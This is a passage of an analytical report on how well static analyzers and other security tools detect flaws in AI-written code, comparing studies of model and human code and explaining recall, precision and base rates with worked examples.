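# Do conventional application security tools fit the flaws in AI-written code?

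## What security tools look for and where their rules come from

Application security is the work of finding and removing flaws that would let an attacker misuse a program, for instance to read another customer's records or run commands on a company's server. Developers leave much of the search to automated tools, which people built largely from records of human programmers' mistakes. Language models now write a growing share of software, from single functions to whole applications. Whether the existing tools suit this AI-written code depends on what each tool can detect and which mistakes the models make. Many of the tools' limits existed before language models did, though they are easy to mistake for new ones.

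### Five kinds of tool

Vendors claim that many commercial products find vulnerabilities. Fong and Okun, in *Web Application Scanners*, remarked that a closer look often "leaves one wondering which tools find what flaws". Examining a tool's inputs and outputs helps answer that question.

A static analyzer examines source code without running it, which is called static application security testing (SAST). It produces a list of alerts, each reporting that a piece of code may be flawed. An alert points the developer to a file, a line and even the affected snippet, according to *Source Code Analysis Tools* by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on web security. Since the analyzer needs neither a server nor test inputs, a team can run it on every change.

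A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and reports the ones that cause failures. It relies on an oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever decides what counts as a failure. The simplest oracle is a crash detector. A fuzzer with only a crash detector would miss a flaw that shows a stranger someone else's bank statement, because the program doesn't crash.

A web scanner takes the address of a running web application, sends requests to the application, and returns a list of suspected vulnerabilities. According to OWASP's *Vulnerability Scanning Tools*, it does this "normally from the outside". Because it works from outside, it can test an application written in any programming language, but it cannot identify the faulty line of code.

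A dependency scanner, also called a software composition analysis tool, compares the third-party packages that a program uses with lists of known vulnerabilities and reports the matches. Semgrep, better known for its static analyzer, sells one. A clean result means only that nobody has published a vulnerability in those packages.

A reviewer, usually a person, uses a review checklist to examine a proposed change, then comments on it or approves it. For example, Network Perspective's *SQL remains parameterized and structural query fragments are allowlisted* is a single checklist item with a passing example, a failing example and notes on what to leave alone. Its stated sources include the documentation of Bandit, a static analyzer for Python, so a reviewer who follows it may miss some of the same flaws as Bandit.

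### From a known bug to a catalogue entry

SQL injection is a convenient flaw to follow, because it is old and simple and nearly every tool has a rule for it. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A web shop might look up a customer's orders like this:

```python
name = request.GET["customer"]
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
```

The visitor's input goes straight into the text of the command. If part of that input reads as SQL, the visitor has rewritten the command. The repair is to send the command and the value separately, in what programmers call a parameterized query:

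```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", [name])
```

Programmers have long known that building SQL queries by joining strings is unsafe. They still do it because it is convenient and because, as Semgrep's *SQL injection* notes, documentation that people copy from still contains unsafe examples.

The oldest reference in MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalogue entry for SQL injection, is a December 1998 article in the hacker magazine Phrack. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, launched a public list of individual vulnerabilities called CVE. Its staff sorted the cases into groups, but these were too coarse for the companies that sold code-checking tools. So in 2005, as MITRE's *History* recounts, they derived 290 types from more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities. The working document that listed these types led to the first Common Weakness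 Enumeration, or CWE, in 2006. SQL injection entered the catalogue from that document in July of that year.

A CVE number identifies one bug in one product, while a CWE number identifies a kind of mistake. The CWE catalogue had 968 entries when OWASP published *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the latest edition of the periodically revised OWASP Top 10. The list groups 248 of those entries under ten headings, which OWASP ranks using contributed test data and a survey of practitioners. Broken access control ranks first, followed by security misconfiguration, software supply chain failures, cryptographic failures and injection.

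Neither list detects anything. Somebody still has to turn "SQL injection" into a test that a machine can run on code.

### Matching a pattern and tracing the data

Bandit's *B608* is one such test. It flags text that resembles an SQL command and that the program builds with a string operation, such as joining pieces with a plus sign or filling in a placeholder. The alert has low confidence, or medium confidence if the text is inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`, the usual Python functions for sending commands to a database. The web shop's first version meets both conditions. The repaired version does not trigger the rule, because it no longer builds the command with string operations. The rule first appeared in Bandit 0.9.0, and its CWE number in version 1.7.3.

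Semgrep's static analyzer works in a similar way. Its rules are patterns that follow the syntax of the source code, and each rule belongs to a CWE class (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 2026).

A rule that only matches a pattern ignores where the data came from. B608 flags a query built from a program's own fixed list of table names just as it flags one built from untrusted input. To tell the two apart, an analyzer needs data flow analysis, which follows values from statement to statement. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) describes a modest first step, which is to find every `execute` call in a program that uses the Django web framework and discard those that receive a fixed string, even if the string passed through a variable first.

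Taint analysis goes further by tracing untrusted input through the program. Whoever writes a rule names the sources, where the input enters, and the sinks, the dangerous operations it may reach. The analyzer then searches for a path from a source to a sink along which nothing makes the input safe. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, stores the program in a database and runs such searches as queries; GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* documents the query for CWE-89. In the web shop, the source is `request.GET`, the sink is `execute`, and the path is two lines long. Real paths are less direct. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the analyzer vendor Snyk, assembled 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications, and 62 of the paths crossed from one file into another.

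The two methods overlap somewhat, since Semgrep can also analyze some data flows in frameworks it supports, but they do disagree in practice. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user complained that Bandit flagged a function that built and returned a query string, while CodeQL did not. The CodeQL side replied that building such a string is harmless unless user-controlled data enters it and the string reaches a place that executes it. After the user supplied more of the code, a second reply gave at least one reason CodeQL had not flagged it, which was that CodeQL had no model of DataFrames, the tables in the popular data library Pandas. Bandit's cruder rule could flag the function without such a model.

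That exchange exposes something the two methods share. Both depend on lists that someone wrote.

The code for Bandit's rule contains a short list that names `execute` and `executemany`. The rule missed strings built with `replace` until a change published on GitHub added that operation to the ones it recognizes. Some rules come from other tools. Astral's *django-raw-sql (S611)*, which flags uses of one Django function, derives from an earlier checker called flake8-bandit.

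CodeQL's lists are much longer, and they matter because CodeQL does not read the source code of the packages that a program uses, so somebody has to describe each package to it. *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security* (Hurlin, 2025) demonstrates the consequence with a small web program that passes a visitor's input to a little-known Python library for running system commands. CodeQL's standard queries reported only an unused variable. After Hurlin wrote a few lines declaring the library's `run` function to be a sink, the same analysis engine reported the full path from the input to `run`.

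GitHub chooses which libraries to add to CodeQL based on popularity and user feedback, according to its *CodeQL code scanning now recognizes more Python libraries and frameworks* (2021). That announcement added SQLAlchemy, a widely used database library. GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* now lists 20 Python database libraries, plus three packages of the SQLAlchemy type, and GitHub invites users to add their own sources and sinks. Semgrep also chooses its supported libraries by popularity. Choosing this way could improve coverage of AI-written code if models stick to popular libraries more than people do. Coverage would be worse for code that wraps its database calls in custom helper functions, which MITRE warns in its SQL injection entry that static tools may miss.

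### When an alert carries information

Suppose a company has 1,000 functions and 100 of them contain a flaw. The base rate is then 10%. This is the share of all examined code that is flawed, whether or not a tool flags it. The table shows the results of running three invented tools on this code, with one alert per flagged function.

| Tool | Functions flagged | Flawed functions among them | Recall | Precision |
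|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real flaws. Tools A and B have the same recall, but tool B's alerts are no better than random selection, because a developer who picked 600 functions at random would also expect to find 60 flawed ones. Tool C is the extreme case. OWASP, whose Benchmark project tests security tools on thousands of small programs, says that a tool that flags every line finds every vulnerability but "adds no value".

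An alert is informative, then, only if precision exceeds the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of sound functions that the tool flags anyway. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

and a line of algebra shows that this is greater than *b* exactly when *r* is greater than *f*. Tool A flags 90 of the 900 sound functions, so *f* is 10% against a recall of 60%. Tool B flags 540 of them, and *f* equals *r*. OWASP's Benchmark scores tools by the difference *r* − *f*, which gives tool A 0.5 and the other two zero.

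The formula also explains why a precision figure means little by itself. If tool A scanned a different 1,000 functions, half of them flawed, with the same *r* and *f*, it would raise 300 true alerts and 50 false ones. Its precision would rise from 40% to 86% although the tool had not changed. Researchers often test AI-written code on tasks they chose because the tasks provoke flaws, so high base rates are common in this field, and they raise precision. In one of the tests by Lunghi and colleagues, 38.6% of the flagged web applications were exploitable, slightly less than the 41.0% of all working applications that were.

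An alert that fails to single out insecure programs may still point to a real weakness on a particular line, and a tool whose alerts are useless on average may have one or two good rules. Calculating any of these measures also requires knowing the real flaws. Tal and colleagues point out that a reference list of flaws may omit some. When it does, correct alerts about those flaws count as false, and the measured precision is too low.

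### Three ways a tool can fail to fit

A tool may have no rule for a flaw, which is the usual problem when the flaw is a missing control, such as an absent authorization check. MITRE's SQL injection entry gives an example in which a program fetches a message by a number that the visitor supplies. MITRE closes the injection hole by forcing the value to be an integer, then adds that a program with several users might also need to check that the user has permission to see the message. Without that check, one user can still read another's messages. An injection rule would not detect this, because the repaired code has no query assembled from an attacker's text and no dangerous path to a sink. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks and business logic errors among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect.

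A tool may also have a rule that misses the form the flaw takes. Hurlin's unlisted library and the string operation that Bandit's developers had to add are examples. Complexity can also make a tool miss a flaw, even when its lists have no gaps. In SATE VI, an evaluation of static analyzers by NIST, the US standards institute, the tools found simple bugs more readily than complex ones in every language tested. So a buyer who sees a tick beside SQL injection in a vendor's coverage table learns little more than that a rule exists.

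In the remaining kind of failure, the tool's alerts and priorities do not match how often flaws occur or how much they matter. The rule exists and fires, but it draws attention to the wrong place. In the web applications that Lunghi and colleagues tested, the most frequent Semgrep alert was for a server that accepted connections on every network address, which the task's specification required. Fixed rankings can also mislead. GitHub gives its SQL injection query a security severity of 8.8, whether a person or a model wrote the code. If a model rarely writes SQL injection but often omits access checks, a team that works through its alerts in order of severity may never reach the larger problem, or may have no alert for it.

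Different tools can fail on the same flaw for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a tool looks for a type of flaw but misses one form of it, a longer list of sinks fixes the problem. A longer list doesn't help with a missing access check, which may require another kind of tool or a human reviewer who knows what the application is for. Correcting wrong weights requires new counts of which flaws occur and which alerts prove true.

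All three failures also occur in human-written code. OWASP lists access control among the things that are hard for static analyzers to check, and MITRE's warning about home-made database functions is not limited to AI-written ones. A gap is specific to AI-written code only if models produce the undetected flaws or the unlisted forms more often than human programmers do.

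## How the flaws in AI-written code differ from those in human code

Separating the gaps specific to AI-written code from those that security tools have always had requires comparing models' mistakes with people's. Two large studies from 2026 did so. In one, models rewrote functions that people had published, and the rewrites usually drew more security alerts than the originals. In the other, code that developers had credited to an AI tool drew fewer alerts than human code from the same projects. These headline results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers held different things constant and counted different alerts.

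### The same function from a person and from a model

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) started from 787,562 functions that people had published on GitHub: 285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. Each function had a docstring, a short comment that describes what the code should do. AI models then wrote three versions of each function from its docstring, name and parameters. A 2025 conference version of the study covered only Python and Java.

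The models are old or small by today's standards. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B for C. The other two were DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with a little over 30 billion parameters. Improta and colleagues scanned all the code with Semgrep's security rules and sorted the alerts by CWE class. The table shows the share of functions with at least one alert.

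| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 8.02% | 8.02% | 5.72% |
| Java | 3.00% | 8.18% | 19.56% | 6.14% |
| C | 8.90% | 9.38% | 9.11% | 6.72% |

The models differ from each other about as much as they differ from people. In Java, DeepSeek's share is more than three times Qwen's, and in Python, Qwen's share is almost equal to that of human code. Qwen's good result in C is partly due to the 16% of its C functions that were empty or malformed, since Semgrep cannot flag code that it cannot parse.

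The totals conceal much larger shifts between classes. The next table counts alerts rather than functions, and figures in round hundreds are approximate.

| Class of flaw | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: OS command injection (CWE-78) | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,300 |
| Python: unsafe XML parsing (CWE-611) | 267 | 4,587 | 6,372 | 3,500 |
| Python: SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
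| Java: sensitive data in logs (CWE-532) | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| Java: active debug code (CWE-489) | 1,948 | 5,700 | 17,533 | 4,700 |
| C: buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| C: race condition (CWE-362) | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

OS command injection resembles SQL injection, except that the untrusted text ends up in a command to the operating system. It makes up a third of the alerts in the OpenAI model's Python code and about 9% of those in human Python code. SQL injection's share of Python alerts hardly varies by author.

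Failure to check for unusual conditions is a characteristic flaw of human-written Python code. It accounts for half of the human Python alerts (13,157), and Semgrep gives most of these its lowest severity. Excluding this class, the OpenAI model would have about three times as many Python alerts as the human authors, instead of 1.6 times as many.

DeepSeek's 19.56% result for Java largely reflects one repeated mistake rather than many different ones. Sensitive data in logs and active debug code together account for 62% of its Java alerts, and Improta and colleagues trace both to logging and debugging lines that belong only in development builds.

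In C, the models' code drew fewer alerts than human code for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. It drew more for race conditions, in which a program checks something, such as whether a file exists, and acts on the answer after it may have changed. gpt-oss seems to have fewer overflow alerts mainly because it wrote less code. Its average C function has 14.5 lines, 45% fewer than the human average of 26.4, but it drew only 23% fewer overflow alerts. Per thousand lines, it has roughly 5.5 overflow alerts, compared with 3.9 for the human code.

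Semgrep raised 13,565 alerts at its top severity levels for the human-written C code and 5,941 for gpt-oss's, a fall of 56%, which is more than the difference in length can explain. But Improta and colleagues suggest that the lines missing from the AI-written code handled errors and edge cases and validated parameters. Some of those lines would have been protections, and Semgrep does not necessarily raise an alert when a protection is absent.

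### Whether newer models keep the pattern

The number of functions with security alerts can differ even between two OpenAI models. On 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java tasks, gpt-oss wrote fewer such functions than GPT-3.5 Turbo had.

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of the model's answers and 22.7% of the human-written originals.

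| Language | Human, any alert | Claude, any alert | Human, high severity | Claude, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

The difference in overall alerts is statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C, so AI-written functions are not always extremely short, as the older models' were.

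These percentages are little evidence of how Claude performs on ordinary work, because the researchers drew the 600 tasks from a benchmark of hard cases. The benchmark included a task only if at least two of the older models had each produced three or more findings on it and shared a type of flaw. The human version did not have to contain any flaw. The sample therefore favors tasks on which models write flawed code, and the gap could be smaller on a random sample.

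The breakdown by class is more informative than the totals. Claude's Python code had 26 command injection alerts, compared with 8 for the human code, and its C code had 18 race condition alerts, compared with 9. The older models had also exceeded people in both classes. On memory safety in C, Claude was close to the human level. The excess of command injection alerts persisted after GPT-3.5, but one small test on selected tasks can't establish that command injection is a lasting weakness of models.

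### Code that developers kept

Developers reject some of a model's suggestions, edit others and test what remains, so the code that ends up in a product usually differs from the model's first answer. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied code that had been through this process. They searched GitHub for comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT", that credit one of eleven AI tools, and worked out which function or file each comment referred to.

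For each piece of AI-written code, they then looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same repository and language, preferably in the same folder and within 20% of its length. The human code had to predate the first sign of AI use in the repository. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units and 7,471 whole files.

CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code, about a quarter fewer for AI. This does not imply an equal difference in vulnerabilities, because the two largest classes of alert in both groups were unused variables and code that never runs, which rarely let an attacker in. Together, these classes made up 44.6% of the classified alerts for AI-written code and 51.0% for human code. The rates of alerts that CodeQL rates as high-risk were practically equal, at 0.514 per thousand lines for AI-written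 code and 0.52 for human code.

Mao and colleagues' results are therefore best read as showing that AI-written code in repositories is about as risky as the human-written code alongside it, as far as CodeQL can detect. That still conflicts with the Python and Java results for rewritten functions. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk alerts in AI-written C and fewer in AI-written Python and Java, whereas Improta and colleagues found the reverse for high-severity alerts.

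An earlier study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), found AI-written code in a similar way but had no human code to compare it with. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe collected files with a comment that named ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine. More than 90% of the files named ChatGPT. CodeQL reported at least one flaw with a CWE number in 861 of 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The share was 16% to 19% for Python files from the two main tools, about 9% for JavaScript and lower still for TypeScript.

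The 12.1% figure has no human baseline, so it cannot be used to judge whether models do better or worse than people. It is also not comparable with the 8% of functions in the paired study, because a file is longer than a function and has more room for a flaw. People may also have written some of the flawed code, since Schreiber and Tippe counted everything after the comment crediting the AI as AI-written, and the median distance from that comment to the first flaw was 43 lines.

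Their list of classes is still useful because it shows that analyzers can detect missing controls, but only those that somebody has written a rule for. Unused variables lead the list again, but one of the most frequent classes in ChatGPT's JavaScript is a failure to limit repeated login attempts, with 81 cases. CodeQL found these because it has a rule for that omission.

### Why rewritten functions and repositories disagree

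Improta and colleagues compare human and AI code on the same tasks by giving each model the description of a function that a person wrote. However, the two versions are at different stages of work. The Python and Java originals came from popular repositories, where other people had had a chance to find mistakes, while the model's version is a first draft from a description of about 25 words or word fragments. This difference would probably favour the published function even if people had written both.

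Mao and colleagues control for project, language and length, but not for the task. If developers give AI tools the low-risk tasks and keep the riskier ones for themselves, the AI-written code will look safe for reasons unrelated to the model. Some of their other findings are consistent with this. Commits with AI-written code touched fewer files and fewer lines than human commits, and a smaller share of them fell within the 30 days before a release (62% compared with 69%).

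In the paired study, the authorship of the AI-written code is certain, but in repositories it depends on a comment. When Mao and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found that a comment did describe the code as AI-generated for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. The mistakes mix some human code into the AI group and make the groups look more alike. Developers who credit a tool may also differ from those who paste its output without saying so. They may be more careful, or they may be students, and the two possibilities bias the result in opposite directions.

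Adjusting for code size widens the disagreement between the two studies. One counts flagged functions, and the other counts alerts per thousand lines. Dividing the alerts in the paired study by the average length of the functions gives about 7 alerts per thousand lines for human Python and about 21 for the OpenAI model's. In C, the adjustment reverses the ranking. The gpt-oss code has fewer alerts in total than the human code (48,222 against 58,061), but more per thousand lines (about 12 against 8).

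Code size could still affect the results through the way functions are matched. Mao and colleagues compare a short AI-written function with a short human one. A person might have written a longer function for the same task as the AI, so the short human function probably does a simpler job. Matching by length removes any effect of brevity on security, including the effect of protections the model left out, whereas Improta and colleagues include that effect in their comparison.

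The studies also used different analyzers and settings. Semgrep checked isolated functions for security flaws only, while CodeQL's alerts also covered code quality. Working on a function in isolation can also put a model at a disadvantage. Suppose a project has its own helper for running system commands. A person working on the project calls the helper, but the model's prompt contains only a docstring that doesn't mention it, so the model calls the operating system directly. Semgrep has rules for the direct call and probably none for the helper, so the same risk may produce an alert for the model's code and none for the person's. This could plausibly explain some of the command injection surplus, though neither study measures how often it happens.

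My best guess from this evidence is that raw model output has more of certain flaws, and that developers remove some of them or avoid using AI where those flaws would matter.

Mao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that developers review and refine what the models suggest. They also found that AI-written code needed more follow-up changes than human code over the next 30 and 90 days, so some of the repair may happen after the code is in the project.

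### Four classes under one vendor's analyzer

The most widely reported figures on AI-written code come from Veracode, a company that sells security testing, and cover only four classes of flaw. The company's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) lists these as SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and insecure cryptographic algorithms. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser, and log injection lets an attacker write false entries into a program's log. Veracode's test has 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each one, a model completes a function from a comment and gets no advice about security. Veracode scanned the results with its own static analyzer, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

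Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, but that average is far from the rates for individual classes of flaw. Models passed about 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of the cryptography tasks, according to Underhill's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026). For cross-site scripting, Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15%. Results for log injection were similarly poor in the 2025 edition, with a failure rate of 88%. The same models would have had a much higher average on a test with more SQL injection tasks and fewer cross-site scripting tasks.

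One plausible reason for the split is that a parameterized query is safe wherever the value comes from, so a model can write one by default. But a value going into a web page or a log may need cleaning, depending on where it came from and where it will appear, and a single function may not show either.

Newer models have barely changed the average score. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven models added for the summer 2026 edition, with 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking after the October update, but Fadilpašić (2026) called the progress slow in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

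Veracode's results rank models and classes of weakness, but they do not compare models with people, because no human programmers completed the 80 tasks. The results also cannot show weaknesses outside the four classes tested, such as a missing access check.

### What a count of alerts can't compare

All these studies share a limit that is clear in Veracode's test, which is that an analyzer reports only the flaws it has rules for. If models made a new kind of mistake, a comparison of alerts would miss it and might even make the models appear to have improved.

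The formula for alerts makes this precise. Take one class of flaw, and let *b* again be the share of functions that contain it, *r* the tool's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of functions that the tool flags is

*a* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

If the tool works equally well on both kinds of code, subtracting the human share from the AI share gives

*a*(AI) − *a*(human) = (*r* − *f*) × (*b*(AI) − *b*(human)).

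The gap in alerts equals the real gap multiplied by *r* − *f*. When a tool has no rule for a class of flaw, *r* and *f* are both zero, so the gap in alerts is also zero, no matter how many more of those flaws the models write.

Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out of their comparison because the same analyzer scanned every author's code. That holds only if the analyzer's rules raise false alarms equally often on each author's code. Suppose that 5% of functions are flawed in both human and AI-written code, and the analyzer catches 60% of the flawed functions in each group. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound human functions and 6% of the sound AI-written ones. It then flags 4.9% of all human functions and 8.7% of all AI-written ones, although the code is equally secure.

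The researchers acknowledge the problem, and their data on code quality contain an example. Nearly half of the 429,247 quality defects in human Python came from a single rule against using names that start with an underscore outside their own class, a convention that open-source developers often break on purpose. The same effect can distort counts for AI-written code, which is more repetitive than human code, so a rule that wrongly flags a common pattern will do so thousands of times. Improta and colleagues inspected a random selection of alerts and saw no systematic false alarms, but they did not estimate how many alerts were correct. The reliability of these comparisons depends partly on how accurate analyzers are on AI-written code.

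### Vulnerabilities that somebody published

One way around the limit is to start from vulnerabilities that people have confirmed and published, however they found them. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab does this with a public tracker. According to *About Vibe Security Radar*, the lab takes a published vulnerability, finds the change that fixed it, and traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. If that earlier change carries the signature of an AI coding tool, such as a co-author tag, a language model checks whether that change caused the flaw.

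Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* used this procedure to link 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, out of 46,831 advisories. The lab rated 43 of them critical or high. It could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, so the 78 cases are about 0.7% of those it could examine.

The number is a minimum because the lab cannot recognize AI-written code once somebody has removed the signature. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* counts about 18 cases in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. The increase could come from more flaws per line, more AI-written code or more tools that sign their work, and the count does not separate these causes.

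The tracker's front page breaks the cases down by month, tool and severity, but not by class of flaw. Georgia Tech gives command injection, authentication bypass and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, as examples. Of the ten recent cases on the page, three involve failures of authentication or authorization, one is cross-site scripting and none is SQL injection. Ten cases are too few to rank the classes, and half come from one project, OpenClaw, but they show that real flaws in AI-written code include types that rarely appear in the alert counts.

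### Differences in frequency and differences in kind

Nearly all the differences these studies measured are in frequency. Semgrep found 43 to 45 classes of flaw in each author's Python code and 27 to 29 in each author's C code, so the models and the people made largely the same kinds of mistakes in different proportions. In C, the five most common quality defects were the same for the human authors, gpt-oss and Qwen, although Improta and colleagues describe the defects of people and models as different in kind.

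Some apparent differences between AI-written and human code are specific to certain models. In Java, Semgrep raised 14 alerts for path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, in the human code. It raised 2,886 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's code and 3,738 in DeepSeek's, but only 4 in Qwen's. Whatever its cause, the surplus was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek, so a rule or warning about AI-written code in general would be misdirected.

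The evidence that some flaws are more frequent in AI-written code is strongest where different analyzers agree. Log injection is a good candidate, because models do badly on it in Veracode's tests and it is among the flaws CodeQL finds most often in AI-written code in repositories, but not in the matched human code. Command injection in Python is another candidate, though the evidence comes only from Semgrep and the missing-helper problem may inflate the count. Whether AI-written code has more serious flaws overall is unsettled, because the answer varies with the language, the model and the amount of human editing.

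If AI-written code has different kinds of flaws from human code, they are more likely to be flaws that these analyzers have no rules for. Hanqing Zhao, who works on Georgia Tech's tracker, says of an agent that builds something without authentication, "that's not a typo". But people forget access checks too, so this may also be only a difference in frequency. Finding out requires a method that does not start from alerts, such as the audit of 200 applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). A clearer case is code that relies on a library the model has invented, because a person would have little reason to make that mistake.

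## What static analyzers catch and miss in AI-written code

Researchers have rarely checked static analyzers against known flaws in AI-written code. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI code generation that leading software engineering venues published in 2025. Eight used static analyzers to judge the code, and in four of those, nobody inspected the results by hand. Firouzi and Ghafari then had people label 1,080 AI-written programs and compared the labels with the results from Semgrep and CodeQL.

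### Programs with human labels

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the programs in Python, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was designed to provoke one class of flaw from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The model also criticized and revised its own code, because an earlier comparison had found that this gave the most secure results. One reviewer checked every program for the flaw that its task targeted, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their verdicts nearly always matched, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

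The reviewers found the targeted flaw in 39% of the programs. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52, while CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. Both precision figures are above 39%, so a program flagged by either tool was more likely than average to have the flaw, and CodeQL's alerts were more reliable than Semgrep's.

These figures give the number of flawed programs that passed each scan, to within a few programs. Of the 1,080 programs, about 421 were flawed and 659 were sound. Semgrep found 54% of the flawed ones, or about 227. Since those made up 52% of the programs it flagged, it must have flagged about 437, 210 of them sound. It passed the other 643, including the 194 flawed programs it missed. The same steps give CodeQL's column in the table. The last column, for programs that at least one tool flagged, also uses the recall (0.30) and precision (0.76)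 that Firouzi and Ghafari give for programs that both tools flagged.

| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Either tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs flagged | 437 | 214 | 485 |
| Flawed programs flagged | 227 | 143 | 244 |
| Programs passed | 643 | 866 | 595 |
| Flawed programs passed | 194 | 278 | 177 |
| Share of passed programs that are flawed | 30% | 32% | 30% |

A clean scan was therefore weak evidence of security. A program picked at random had a 39% chance of containing the targeted flaw, and a program that Semgrep had passed still had a 30% chance. In general, with *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate as before, passing a scan multiplies the odds of a flaw by

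(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*).

Semgrep flagged about 32% of the sound programs and CodeQL about 11%, so the factor is 0.68 for Semgrep and 0.74 for CodeQL. CodeQL's factor is close to Semgrep's even though its recall is much lower, because it rarely flags a sound program.

Running both tools hardly helped. Semgrep also caught most of the flawed programs that CodeQL caught. CodeQL found about 17 that Semgrep had missed, but it also flagged about 31 sound programs that Semgrep had passed.

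These errors don't show up in the totals. Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the true share of flawed ones, because its 194 misses and 210 false alarms nearly cancel out. A researcher could have used Semgrep to estimate accurately how much of GPT-4o's code was flawed, even though nearly half the programs it flagged were false alarms.

Firouzi and Ghafari also write that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's agree with the labels. But their recall and precision figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which puts CodeQL ahead. The counts above are based on recall and precision. Agreement is also a poor measure, because a tool that never raised an alert would agree with the labels on 61% of these programs.

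The reviewers looked only for the targeted flaw, so a program they labeled secure may have others. Nobody has checked the many alerts that the tools raised about other classes of flaw. Ten answers to one task also tend to resemble each other, so the 1,080 programs provide less evidence than 1,080 independent ones would.

The model's self-criticism may have made the test harder for the analyzers by removing the most recognizable flaws first. A missing check is easier to detect than an inadequate one. In one example, GPT-4o had written a check meant to keep redirects within a trusted domain. An attacker could get around it, but the analyzers raised no alert.

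### The same tools on three benchmarks

On other tasks, analyzers do far better or far worse than this. Lunghi and colleagues measured the recall of Semgrep and Bandit on three sets of Python tasks, counting a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. Each set has its own way of deciding whether a program is insecure, and none of them relies on the analyzers:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks aimed at the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. A program is insecure if it fails a security test.
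- BaxBench asks for the server side of a web application, in 84 tasks. An application is insecure if a prepared exploit succeeds against it.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks that cover 18 classes of flaw. A language model judges whether an attacker could exploit the program.

The table covers only working programs. It omits one model's BaxBench results because that model produced just 12 working applications. The false alarm rates are calculated from the other published percentages.

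| Benchmark | Model | Base rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 83.3% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 80.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 41.5% | 30.8% | 68.0% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 32.4% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
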